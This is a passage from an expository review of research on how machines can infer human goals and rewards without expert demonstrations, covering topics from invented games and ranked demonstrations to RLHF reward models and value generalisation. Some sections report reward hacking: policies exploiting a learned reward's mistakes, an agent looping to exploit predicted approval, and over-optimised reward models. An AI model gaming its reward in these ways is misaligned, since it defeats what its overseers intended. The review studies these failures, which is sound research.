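The researchers translated the games into programs by hand, which left room for misinterpretation. As a check, they ran each program on the recorded behaviour of the person who had invented the game. Of the 98 participants, 56 had at some point satisfied every part of the program for their game, and 86 had satisfied at least one part. Some of the others may have tried and failed.

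### Can a machine invent games people would play?

If people build goals from reusable parts, a machine with the same parts should be able to invent plausible games. Davidson and colleagues trained a scoring formula to distinguish the 98 human games from about 100,000 copies, each corrupted by replacing part of the program with a random piece. A search procedure then altered and recombined programs, keeping the best-scoring game of each type, with types defined by features such as the number of throwing or stacking elements.

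A hundred people rated a sample of the games without knowing who or what had made them. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Games by people | Machine-made games of the same types | Machine-made games of new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

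The differences between the first two columns were not statistically significant. In most matched pairs, the machine's game and the human game rewarded substantially different behaviour, so the machine had not simply copied the human games. It did less well with new types of game, where the parts often made sense individually but did not fit together. The last column also overstates how well the machine did, because the researchers dropped the ten games of new types that their own formula had scored lowest.

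The raters agreed little, and even the games created by people scored below the midpoint for human-likeness. One possible reason is that a language model had rewritten all the descriptions in a uniform style. The experiment shows that the program format can produce acceptable variations on games people already play. It gives less support to the idea that the machine invents goals as people do.

### Inferring a goal that someone has invented

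An observer can also treat another person's goal as a program and try to work out what it is. For *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 394 goals for a simple computer game in which the player launches a ball by choosing its power and angle. One player, for instance, awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. Players made at least six attempts at each of their own goals.

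With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, there are only 36,000 possible shots, so a computer could calculate the score of every shot under every goal. The method gave near misses some of the credit for a good shot, then treated the player as roughly Boltzmann-rational. Given between two and eight candidate goals, it chose the one that made the player's attempts most probable. It did substantially better than chance regardless of the number of candidates.

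This is IRL with amateur demonstrators, which makes it more relevant to the argument from human learning than a test on expert play would be. However, the task was easier because the correct goal was always among the candidates and the researchers had excluded goals at which the player scored on fewer than two attempts. The calculation also assumes that players try to make every shot as good as possible, although some may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes.

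The players were not very good at judging in advance how difficult their own goals would be. Their difficulty ratings correlated with how precise a shot had to be only after they had tried it, and then only weakly (r = 0.22).

### Choosing which goal to pursue

If people often learn how hard a goal is only by attempting it, their progress could help them decide what to attempt next. A goal that someone has mastered offers no further progress, and neither does an impossible one. Earlier experiments had found that people choose activities partly by how fast their performance is improving. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues point out that progress doesn't always show in performance. Someone trying the combinations of a lock fails every time until the last, but each failure brings them closer to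 opening it.

Their 175 participants played alchemists who had to discover the recipes for six potions. On each of 144 trials, a participant chose a potion, tried some ingredients in a particular order and saw whether the flask filled. Nobody paid them for success. A potion with two ingredients had 12 possible recipes and one with four had 24. The researchers measured how much searching remained:

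search remaining = 1 − (recipes tried / possible recipes)

After nine failed attempts at a two-ingredient potion, this is 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. A measure of progress based on performance would still be zero.

Participants chose the four-ingredient potions more often than the others, although they succeeded at them less often. The model that best described 63% of participants combined past success with how much searching remained. A version that also included how some recipes built on others best described 22%, and the model based on changes in performance best described only 12%. On average, participants favoured potions they rarely succeeded in making but had nearly worked out. Many stayed with one potion until they had solved it, then moved on to the next. But eight participants mostly kept making a few potions they already knew.

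The task suits this measure particularly well because one success revealed the whole recipe, and nothing before it improved performance. Jugglers, however, improve gradually and can see themselves improving, so ordinary learning progress may be a better guide for juggling.

### An objective for choosing objectives

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a more general theory. A subjective function is a higher-order objective that a person uses to compare possible goals, and it depends on the person's own current state. Once they have chosen a goal, reaching it has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. Gershman's main candidate for the higher-order objective is the expected prediction error, which is the total of the pleasant surprises, minus the unpleasant ones, that pursuing the goal should bring:

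expected prediction error = average of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

δ = reward now + γV̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

V̂ is the person's own estimate of the reward to come, and γ is the discount factor. The formula for δ has the same form as potential shaping, with the person's estimate as the potential. The estimates along the way cancel out, which leaves:

expected prediction error = V − V̂

V is the reward that the person would really get on average, and V̂ is what they expect at the start. If we ignore discounting and count each goal as finished once someone reaches it, both are simply chances of success. Here are some invented examples:

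| Goal | Real chance of success | Chance the person expects | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie a shoelace | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Juggle three balls | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Juggle ten balls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beat a strong chess player | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The person should choose to juggle three balls. As their expectations catch up with their ability, the goal loses its appeal and they look for another. For a fixed goal, the starting estimate does not depend on what they do next, so the best way to pursue the goal is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

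The theory also deals with the problem that anyone who can choose their own rewards could declare every outcome a success. They would soon expect success everywhere, and their expected prediction error would fall to zero.

The theory is hard to apply because people do not know V. Someone who knew that they would succeed 70% of the time would no longer expect to succeed only 30%. They need a separate reason to think they will beat their own expectations, such as remembering that practice usually helps. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. It is also unclear whether the framework explains the potion experiment. A participant who knew that a potion had only 12 possible recipes could predict their success fairly accurately, and should then have had little reason to prefer one potion to another.

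Gershman draws on existing studies for evidence. In a gambling task, people's happiness from moment to moment depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. The evidence closest to goal-setting comes from Chu and Schulz's experiments with children aged 4 and 5. When an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach, but when the adult suggested playing a game to get the pencil, they tended to jump for a higher one. Children who had to collect some stickers walked straight to them, but most of those invited to play followed a spiral marked on the floor.

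Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable results, which teach them about their own abilities. This is plausible, but the children may just have enjoyed jumping, and he cites no measurement of what they expected. People also return to games they mastered long ago, so he also describes a version of the theory that combines expected prediction error with ordinary value. No experiment has tested whether either version predicts which goals people choose.

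### What instructions and familiar games supply

Davidson and colleagues remark that people who enter a new environment can create goals there without extensive demonstrations. Their participants invented games for a room they had never seen. But they were adults who had presumably thrown paper into bins, built towers and kept score many times before. The three most common structures in their programs together make a game of throwing a ball into a bin. The instructions also asked for a game with a scoring system, so participants did not have to come up with the idea of scoring themselves.

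The system that generated games is also not evidence that goals can come from nothing. Its search began with random programs, but it learned what a good game looks like from the 98 games people had created, and the researchers had designed its programming language around those games. Sampling programs at random from that language gave much worse results.

The other experiments supplied even more of the goal. Molinaro and colleagues provided a menu of potions. In the picture experiments, labels told participants exactly which outcome to aim for, and participants had to find the right actions by trial and error. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the experimenter specifying the reward function as a programmer would. Participants could learn without demonstrations only because the experimenter could state the reward function in words.

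Gareth Wild, whom Davidson and colleagues mention because he set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park, is a better example for the argument from human learning. He had probably never seen anyone do this, but anyone who has collected stickers knows the aim of completing a set. Like the block-throwing game, his goal may have combined familiar elements in a new way.

People can therefore set themselves a new goal without a demonstration, but it is unclear whether they could do so without having seen its parts in other people's games and projects. Researchers could test this by teaching one group of children an unfamiliar rule, such as that the lowest score wins, and then asking them and an untaught group to invent games. If the rule appeared mainly in the taught group's games, that would suggest that children draw on goals they have learned from others, whereas if it appeared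 equally often in both, that would suggest they rely less on examples.

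## Can machines learn rewards without expert demonstrations?

Researchers have tried replacing the expert demonstrations used in standard IRL with demonstrations by less skilled people, the state in which people leave a room, or people's judgements of a machine's behaviour. Others have given machines experience of many earlier tasks, or let them choose their own goals. Most of these methods still need some information about what people want. Methods that let machines choose their own goals don't, because they aren't designed to learn what people want.

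### Bad demonstrations in order of merit

A poor player of a video game can often tell which of two poor attempts went better. T-REX, which Brown and others introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns from such rankings. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the total for a recording is the sum over its states. Training adjusts the network to make the observed rankings as probable as possible under this formula:

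P(recording j ranks above recording i) = exp(total of j) / (exp(total of i) + exp(total of j))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, but here it describes the person who ranks the recordings rather than the person who made them, so the demonstrator can have any level of skill.

Suppose a clumsy walker takes three routes with 6, 4 and 2 muddy squares, then ranks them in that order from worst to best. An IRL method that assumes he chose well would infer that he hardly minds mud. T-REX can fit the ranking with a penalty for each muddy square, which makes a route with no mud better than any he demonstrated. But if the muddier routes were also longer, a penalty for distance would fit the ranking equally well.

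T-REX played Atari games significantly better than its demonstrators, and it worked despite a modest number of ranking mistakes. Its reward therefore had to rank play that was better than any in the recordings. This is a limited form of generalisation, because the game stayed the same. *TROFI* (2025) applies the method to a fixed collection of recordings, and people need to rank only some of them.

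A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), does not need the human ranking. It adds random noise to the demonstrated behaviour and assumes that noisier versions are worse. This is reasonable only if the demonstrator was doing better than chance, because otherwise noise would not make the behaviour worse and the ranking would be meaningless.

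### Demonstrators who are still learning

T-REX can also rank recordings by date, assuming that people tend to improve with practice. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) treat the changes in behaviour themselves as evidence of a person's preferences.

Their simplest example has two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. In the extreme case, each action is equally likely to produce either fruit. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. But a novice who tries one action, gets a banana and tries the same action again probably likes bananas.

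Giles and Chan then built an environment with four possible reward functions that differed only by shaping, so a demonstrator who had finished learning would behave identically under all of them. After 500 recordings of this demonstrator, an observer had learned nothing about which reward function was right. An observer of a fairly consistent learner (β = 5) became practically certain of the right one. Recordings of a learner can therefore contain information about the reward function that is missing from any number of expert recordings.

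The advantage was less general in an ordinary 5 by 5 grid, where learners were more informative when demonstrators chose noisily (β = 2), but demonstrators who had finished learning were more informative when choices were consistent (β = 10). The observer also had to know that it was watching a learner. An observer that mistook a learner for someone who had finished learning gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% chance of guessing it from 25 possibilities, even after 181 recordings. Getting the details of the learning process wrong usually mattered much less. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiments don't show how well any such model would fit a person.

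Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out another advantage of novices. A driver learning a new circuit gets into situations, some of them dangerous, that an expert would never enter, and so shows an observer which ones to avoid. Their method assumes that each change in the learner's policy is a step in the direction that most increases its expected reward:

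change in policy = step size × (effect of policy changes on feature counts) × reward weights

The observer estimates the first three quantities from recordings and looks for the weights that best explain the whole series of changes. Unlike an earlier method, which required the learner to improve at every step, this one allows steps that make performance worse, as people's steps often do.

### Gestures and consistent mistakes

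People also communicate goals without pursuing them, for instance by pointing. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to interpret any kind of behaviour, given enough examples of it paired with the goals behind it. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. The method does not assume a planner, because the network learns directly which behaviour goes with which rewards.

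In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The "demonstrations" were gestures in which the hand reached towards the goal without carrying anything. The network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 gestures and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. For new tasks, it inferred the reward from gestures alone. Schwarzer and colleagues scored policies by how close the object was to the goal on average, where 0 means no closer than at the start and 1 means at the goal throughout. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward.

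Three standard methods, including AIRL and behavioural cloning, scored about zero. They treat a demonstration as an example of how to do the task, so they could not learn the task from gestures in which nobody moved the object. The comparison with the true reward is more informative than the comparison with these methods.

The method could learn from demonstrators who always reached for the wrong place, because a consistent error is easy to undo once the network has learned it. In an easier task of this kind, where the hand only had to reach a point, the method scored 0.79 with 80,000 labelled states, compared with 0.96 for the true reward.

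These results come from demonstrators who made the same kinds of errors in training and testing. The learned reward also failed in regions the labelled states did not cover. Schwarzer and colleagues found that policies could exploit falsely high rewards there, so they had to sample states from every region a policy might explore. The method does not need expertise, but it relies heavily on labels, which infants do not seem to need.

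### An intact vase

In Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, a robot infers preferences without seeing any behaviour. Alice has been using a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase, which stands on the shortest route. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door would break it. The argument for going round the vase has four steps:

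1. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it.
2. If she had not cared, she would have taken the shortest routes across the room, and would probably have broken it at some point.
3. If she had wanted it intact, she would have walked round it, and it would still be there.
4. The vase is intact, so she probably wants it that way.

The strength of the conclusion depends on how many chances Alice had to break the vase. Suppose that an indifferent Alice would break it on 10% of her trips across the room, and a careful Alice on 1%. After one trip, the vase survives with probability 0.90 or 0.99, so finding it intact is only weak evidence that she cares. After 20 trips, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.82. If the robot starts from even odds and finds the vase intact, the probability that she cares is then 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12) = 0.87. The carpet would look the same whether or not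 Alice minded people walking on it, so the robot can't learn from it whether she does.

Like the observer of the clean boots, the algorithm makes this calculation by adding up the probabilities of all the paths Alice could have taken. It then combines the inferred reward with the reward for following her instruction.

Shah and colleagues compared this with the simpler precaution of penalising the robot for changing anything. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot penalised for changes broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in place. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences went round the train and the vase. In another test, the robot had no instructions but found two apples in a basket near some trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and picked more.

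The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice was likely to take. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot inferred almost nothing and broke it on the way to its own destination. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) also note, in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, that if Alice's room is messy, the robot will not infer that she wants it clean, even though she may only have been too busy to tidy it.

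### One state of a balancing robot

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world, and Shah and colleagues also gave their robot full knowledge of how the world worked and a list of the features that might matter. Lindner and Shah relaxed these requirements. Their algorithm samples likely pasts by working backwards from the observed state. One network guesses which action led to that state, and another guesses the state before it. Repeating this produces a plausible history. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that history, using a policy trained on its current guess at the reward. The two simulations determine how it changes the guess:

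change in reward weights ∝ features in the backward simulation − features in the forward simulation

If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward simulation but not in the backward one, so the algorithm lowers the reward for a broken vase. This is the maximum-entropy IRL update, with a simulated history in place of a recorded demonstration.

The algorithm learns its features separately from the reward, using random movements in the simulator, because a single state contains too little information to identify the relevant features. A network that learned both together might reward only being in that exact state.

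In the best-known test, the algorithm received one state of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. It learned to get into roughly that position, although the head sometimes touched the ground. There was no true reward function for balancing, so Lindner and Shah judged the result by watching videos. The state included the speed of each joint as well as its position, which made the task somewhat easier.

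Lindner and Shah contrast this with the 750 human comparisons that taught a simulated cheetah to run. The contrast is less favourable than it looks, because the single state came from a policy that could already balance, whereas the people who made the comparisons didn't need a cheetah that could already run. The algorithm needs far less data than standard IRL, but in this test it still relied on an expert. The test also used the same body and simulator throughout, so it provides no evidence about whether the reward would carry over to a different robot.

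### Judgements and written instructions

Comparisons let people teach tasks that they cannot do themselves. A person watches two clips, or reads two answers, and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, usually with the same formula as T-REX. The system then trains on the reward model's scores, so the person does not have to judge every attempt. This is now a standard stage in training language models.

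A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how much the choice matters. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) therefore also ask people whether either option is dangerous. They give a preference for the first of two actions a value of 0.75, or 1 if the person prefers it because the other is dangerous. When someone warns of a danger, the machine also asks about other actions it could take in the same place. People trained a small mobile robot this way in a few minutes. The machine learns a policy directly, without a reward model, so it has no separate reward function to reuse when its surroundings change.

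Written principles can replace some human judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used a language model to pick which of two responses better followed a principle from a written list, and trained a reward model on its choices. The language model compared responses for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

A language model can also write the reward function. In *Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, a language model read a description of a robot task and the code of its simulator, then wrote several reward programs. The researchers trained a policy on each program and gave the results back to the language model, which revised the best program. The final programs worked better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks. But the search depended on a separate measure of success that people supplied for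 each task, so the language model worked out how to reward progress towards a goal that people had chosen.

### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model has to score whatever the system in training produces, including answers unlike any that people have judged. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training language models to reason, found that questions unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse. Larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, were better at scoring unfamiliar answers. The developers avoided the problem of generalisation by using only questions from the reward model's own training data. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where they could check answers automatically. When they had included mathematics in early experiments, scores on a mathematics test fell by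 2%.

Familiar questions only partly solve the problem, because the answers change during training. The reward model has learned from the answers of earlier systems but has to score those of the current one. Tang, Chen and He (2026) call this reward shift in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. In their theory, they treat the resulting error as separate from the error from having too few questions and answers.

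Training a system harder to raise its score moves its answers further from those people judged. Gao and others (2023) found that as training moved a language model away from its starting point, the quality of its answers first rose and then levelled off or fell. The agent that moved in loops to exploit its own predictions of a caregiver's approval had a similar problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats such failures as a structural weakness of optimising any stand-in for what people want.

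More comparisons help, but surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much a system can gain from M comparisons. They measure how far it has moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, K, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The ceiling is:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

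Here σ is the standard deviation of the true quality of answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The part that depends on M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is on average at most about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one, and this bound grows very slowly with n.

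If every answer is relevant (p = 1) and K is large enough not to limit the gain, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow only up to 5.4. The formula also suggests that K, the limit on how far a system can move from its starting point, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller K, the system leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and with a larger one it risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

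Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. However, a reward model with 70 billion parameters made all the comparisons and also served as the true standard of quality. The test therefore shows how well small models learn the preferences of a large one, which are probably more consistent than people's.

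The effect of making the systems in training more capable is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise, but also that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more effectively. Gao and others earlier found that the size of the system in training made little difference, but they tried only two sizes.

### Experience of earlier tasks

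Someone who sees a person walk towards a light switch on a wall will guess that the person wants to reach the switch, not just to stand in front of it. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) use this example in *Basis for Intentions* to argue that a machine also needs to know which goals are likely. In one approach, meta-IRL, the machine first solves many IRL problems to learn what rewards tend to look like. It then needs fewer demonstrations for a new problem, but it still needs demonstrations for all the earlier ones.

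Abdulhai and colleagues instead let the machine practise many tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a known reward for each. From these tasks it learns a shared set of features, φ, and a separate list of weights, w, for each task:

reward = φ · w

It also learns how much of each feature to expect in future after each action. When it meets a new demonstrator, it already has likely features and a rough idea of how to obtain them, so it mainly has to find the weights. It starts from the average of the weights it has learned and adjusts them to fit the demonstrations.

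In one experiment, the machine was first trained to collect one kind of fruit at a time. It then received demonstrations from an expert whose preference was 80% for red fruit, 20% for orange and none for green, a mixture that was not in its training. After 100 demonstrations, it predicted the expert's rewards better than the rival methods did after 1,000. However, even after 10,000 demonstrations, the policy it learned earned 15 less than the expert's total of 40, though the rivals did worse.

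Part of the improvement seems to have come from the way the method represents rewards, rather than from practice. A version with no earlier practice did at least as well as the rival methods at collecting fruit and at driving on a motorway, though it did poorly on a roundabout, the most complex of the three settings. The new goals also came from the same surroundings as the practice tasks, and the researchers had to design tasks relevant to what the expert would later do.

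This method is the closest to the suggestion that people infer goals quickly because they have years of experience. It needs fewer expert demonstrations, but it still needs some. ToMnet learned about goals by watching many artificial agents, which suggests that the earlier experience need not be of experts.

### Machines that choose their own goals

An autotelic agent sets its own goals and learns to achieve them. It might choose a position for some blocks, try to put them there, and reward itself if it succeeds. If it fails, it can still learn how to reach whatever position the blocks ended up in. The agent needs no demonstrations, since it can generate as many goals and attempts as it has time for.

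An agent that sets its own goals cannot be wrong about them in the way that an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method can be wrong about a driver's goal. If the agent decides that success means a tower of red blocks, that is its goal, though it may still fail to recognise such a tower when it sees one. But for the same reason, nothing connects its goals to anyone else's. The rule that generates them may favour goals that are new or goals on which the agent is making progress, and a household robot could meet either criterion by rearranging its owner's bookshelves every night.

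In *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents*, Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this conflict. An agent that decided everything without regard to people would probably be useless to them. They propose agents that choose their own goals but remain open to teaching, as children are.

Sigaud and colleagues take as their model a 1976 study by Wood and others, in which a tutor helped 30 children aged 3 to 5 build a wooden pyramid. The task needed 15 steps, and with help the children took about 40 on average. Much of the tutor's work was to get the children interested in the pyramid, bring them back to it when they wandered off, and stop them giving up. The tutor also gave demonstrations, but no child copied one blindly, and the children imitated only actions they could already do fairly well. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations mainly showed the children what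 to aim for next. The younger children could not build the pyramid alone, but they took apart correctly joined blocks less often than wrongly joined ones, so they seem to have understood part of the goal before they could achieve it.

If machines could learn like this, a demonstration would only need to make the goal clear, and the machine could work out how to reach it by practising. The machine would also have to adopt the goal. An IRL system does this because its engineers built it to, but an autotelic agent has its own goals, and a tutor would have to compete with them.

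### What the methods still take from people

These methods show that a machine can learn a reward without anyone who is good at the task, but not that it can learn what people want without human input. When the demonstrator is unskilled, the machine needs a ranking, a label or an accurate account of how the demonstrator learns. This fits Mindermann and Armstrong's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how they plan. In most cases, someone still needs a relevant skill, even if it is only recognising success.

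| What replaces the expert's recordings | What people still supply | Who still has to be competent |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked poor demonstrations | Recordings, and usually a ranking | Whoever ranks them |
| Demonstrators who are learning | Recordings of practice, and a model of how the demonstrator learns | Nobody at first, but the demonstrator must respond to reward |
| Behaviour with known goals | Many examples, with rewards for a wide range of states | Whoever labels the states |
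| The state of the world | Surroundings that people have arranged or looked after | Whoever arranged them |
| Comparisons | Judgements of the machine's behaviour | The judge |
| Written principles and reward programs | Principles, task descriptions and measures of success | Whoever writes them |
| Experience of earlier tasks | Relevant practice tasks, and a few demonstrations | The task designer and the demonstrator |
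| Self-set goals | A range of possible goals, and a rule for choosing among them | Nobody, unless the goals are to be useful to someone |

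## What does the human case show about generalisation in machine learning?

According to the argument from human learning, learning from demonstrations lacks something that people have. This conclusion can be interpreted in several ways, and evidence for one interpretation can count against another.

### Three possible conclusions

The human case could show that demonstrations are unnecessary. One working example is enough to establish this, and the robot that worked out that Alice wanted her vase intact is as good an example as any child. But a learner that needs no demonstrations may still generalise badly. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that their robot learns only from things that took Alice some effort, so it can learn nothing from a dusty vase.

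It could also mean that relying on demonstrations causes poor generalisation. In that case, machines should do better with some other kind of data. Or it could mean that people generalise well because of inductive biases that machines lack, in which case a machine with the right assumptions should do well even with ordinary demonstrations. Two experiments would help to separate these explanations:

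| Change to the machine | Result if demonstrations are to blame | Result if missing assumptions are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Same assumptions, different kind of data | Better generalisation | Little change |
| Same demonstrations, human-like assumptions | Little change | Better generalisation |

Both changes might help, since both explanations could be partly right. Comparing people with machines is not enough to separate the explanations, because people differ from machines in both their assumptions and the data they have seen.

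Other kinds of data have not solved the problem so far. Reward models trained on comparisons also become unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Even rewards that engineers write by hand can overfit. An engineer often starts with a simple measure of success, such as 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, then adds rewards for progress because the simple measure is hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that engineers who adjust such rewards by trial and error can end up with one that suits a particular learning algorithm and works less well with others. This happened without demonstrations, though the parallel is loose because the reward overfits to an algorithm rather than to a place.

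Changing the learner while keeping the demonstrations has worked better. *BC-IRL* used the same demonstrations as the methods it was compared with and succeeded about twice as often when the targets were most widely spread, so the demonstrations contained enough information for a much better reward. This is evidence against blaming the demonstrations. It does not support the claim about human inductive biases, because the improvement came from a different way of fitting the reward that was not especially human.

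The difficulty comes partly from a lack of variety, because the observer saw the walker in only one park. Neither a thousand walks there nor a thousand rankings of its two paths would have shown whether he disliked mud or liked trees. To find out, the observer would have had to watch him in a second park.

Researchers can also vary what people see. *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference From Demonstrations* (2024) used a navigation task to study how the information in demonstrations affects whether people infer an agent's objectives or rely on what it did in similar situations. The results challenged earlier findings. It would also be useful to weaken people's assumptions, for example by replacing the mud and trees with meaningless coloured squares. If people then generalised as badly as a standard IRL method, that would suggest they normally depend on knowing what other people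 tend to like.

### Teaching the same values to different learners

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, came close to changing a machine's assumptions while keeping its data the same. They imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalises it for stealing sweets and would like it to learn not to steal other things either. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar to stealing sweets. They measure representational alignment, meaning how closely a machine's similarity judgements agree with people's.

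Their learners predict the rating of a new action from the ratings of familiar ones, giving more weight to those that are more similar. In a simple case with two familiar actions, both equally similar to the new one, the formula is:

predicted rating = s × (rating 1 + rating 2) / (1 + t)

Here s is the similarity between the new action and each familiar one, and t is the similarity between the two familiar ones. A rating of 0 is neutral. Suppose that stealing sweets and shoplifting are both rated −3 and t is 0.5. If people put the similarity of bicycle theft to each of them at 0.6, the prediction is 0.6 × (−6) / 1.5 = −2.4. A learner that puts it at 0.2 predicts −0.8, so it has hardly learned that stealing a bicycle is wrong. An equally large mistake about t, using 0.1 instead of 0.5, would give −3.3, which is closer to −2.4. Wynn and colleagues show more generally that mistakes about the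 similarity between new and familiar actions do more damage than mistakes about the similarity among familiar ones.

The main experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People in the United States rated each action for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness, loyalty and difficulty. Each learner received feedback on 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. The learners differed in which language model supplied their similarity judgements. Their training data also varied somewhat because each learner chose which actions to try, but all of them had plenty of chances to try the same 25.

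Learners with more human-like similarity judgements chose new actions that people considered more moral. The correlation was 0.63, and it rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only the similarities between old and new actions, as their theory predicted. The same pattern appeared for every quality except difficulty, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on who does it.

Language models with more human-like similarity judgements might also be better in other ways that explain the result. To check this, the researchers gradually blended each model's judgements with people's, and every model's performance improved. They also tried a learner that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. While learning about morality, it chose actions with an average rating of 44, compared with 80 for a learner using human judgements. When the reward was the length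 of the description, the length-based learner scored 80 and the one using human judgements scored 70. Human assumptions are therefore useful for learning human values in particular. In simulations, learners whose similarity judgements were bad enough did worse than one that ignored similarity.

The evidence is mixed on whether human-like learners are also safer while they learn. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the more human-like learners took slightly more bad actions during training (correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2).

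This is the best support here for the claim that human-like inductive biases improve generalisation, but it is less clear that machines lack them. When Wynn and colleagues let chatbots choose the actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice during learning, which left little room for improvement. The researchers attribute this to extensive training on human preferences. If that is right, a machine can acquire roughly human assumptions from a lot of human data, without anyone building them in.

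### Working out one value from another

Similarity may explain how disapproval of stealing sweets extends to stealing bicycles. It is less useful for explaining reactions to an outcome unlike anything anyone has seen. De Font-Reaulx argues that people can still predict one another's reactions to such outcomes because human values have what he calls a rational structure, in which most things people want serve other things they want.

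He considers this more promising than relying on statistics. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band because it has data on millions of listeners, but there are no such data for a new kind of catastrophe. The value generalisation problem also grows with a machine's abilities, because the machine needs to predict how people would feel about all the ways it can change the world. If it can only choose the next song, it only needs to predict musical tastes.

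His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

The first term, r(o), is how much the person values o for itself. The impact of o on x is the expected value of x if o happens minus the expected value of x if o does not, both calculated from the person's beliefs.

In this invented example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Catching flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes her chance of catching it is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it. The jab itself is worth −2 because it makes her arm sore.

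Impact = (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

V(vaccinated) = −2 + 6 = 4

The total is positive, so she gets vaccinated. If a doctor then convinces her that she is immune to flu, the impact falls to 0 and the total to −2, and she should refuse. A machine that had inferred only that Miriam likes being vaccinated would still book her an appointment. The observer can also predict preferences that Miriam has never had the chance to show. If sharing an office with a coughing colleague would raise her risk from 10% to 30%, she should value it at −20.

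An observer can also work backwards from Miriam's choice to her rewards. If she accepts a sore arm worth −2 from a vaccine that cuts her risk of flu by 6 percentage points, flu must be worth less than −2 / 0.06, or about −33, to her. But this assumes that she got vaccinated to avoid flu. She may have done it because her employer insisted, or to protect her grandmother. The observer needs background knowledge to choose among these explanations, as with mud and trees.

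De Font-Reaulx blames the way IRL usually represents values, as a single number for each outcome, which can record that Miriam wants to be vaccinated but not why. This criticism seems only partly fair. If an IRL method's model of the world includes flu and the vaccine's effect on it, the method can attach a penalty to flu, and planning will then favour vaccination. De Font-Reaulx himself says that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. IRL then needs a good account of a person's beliefs about cause and effect.

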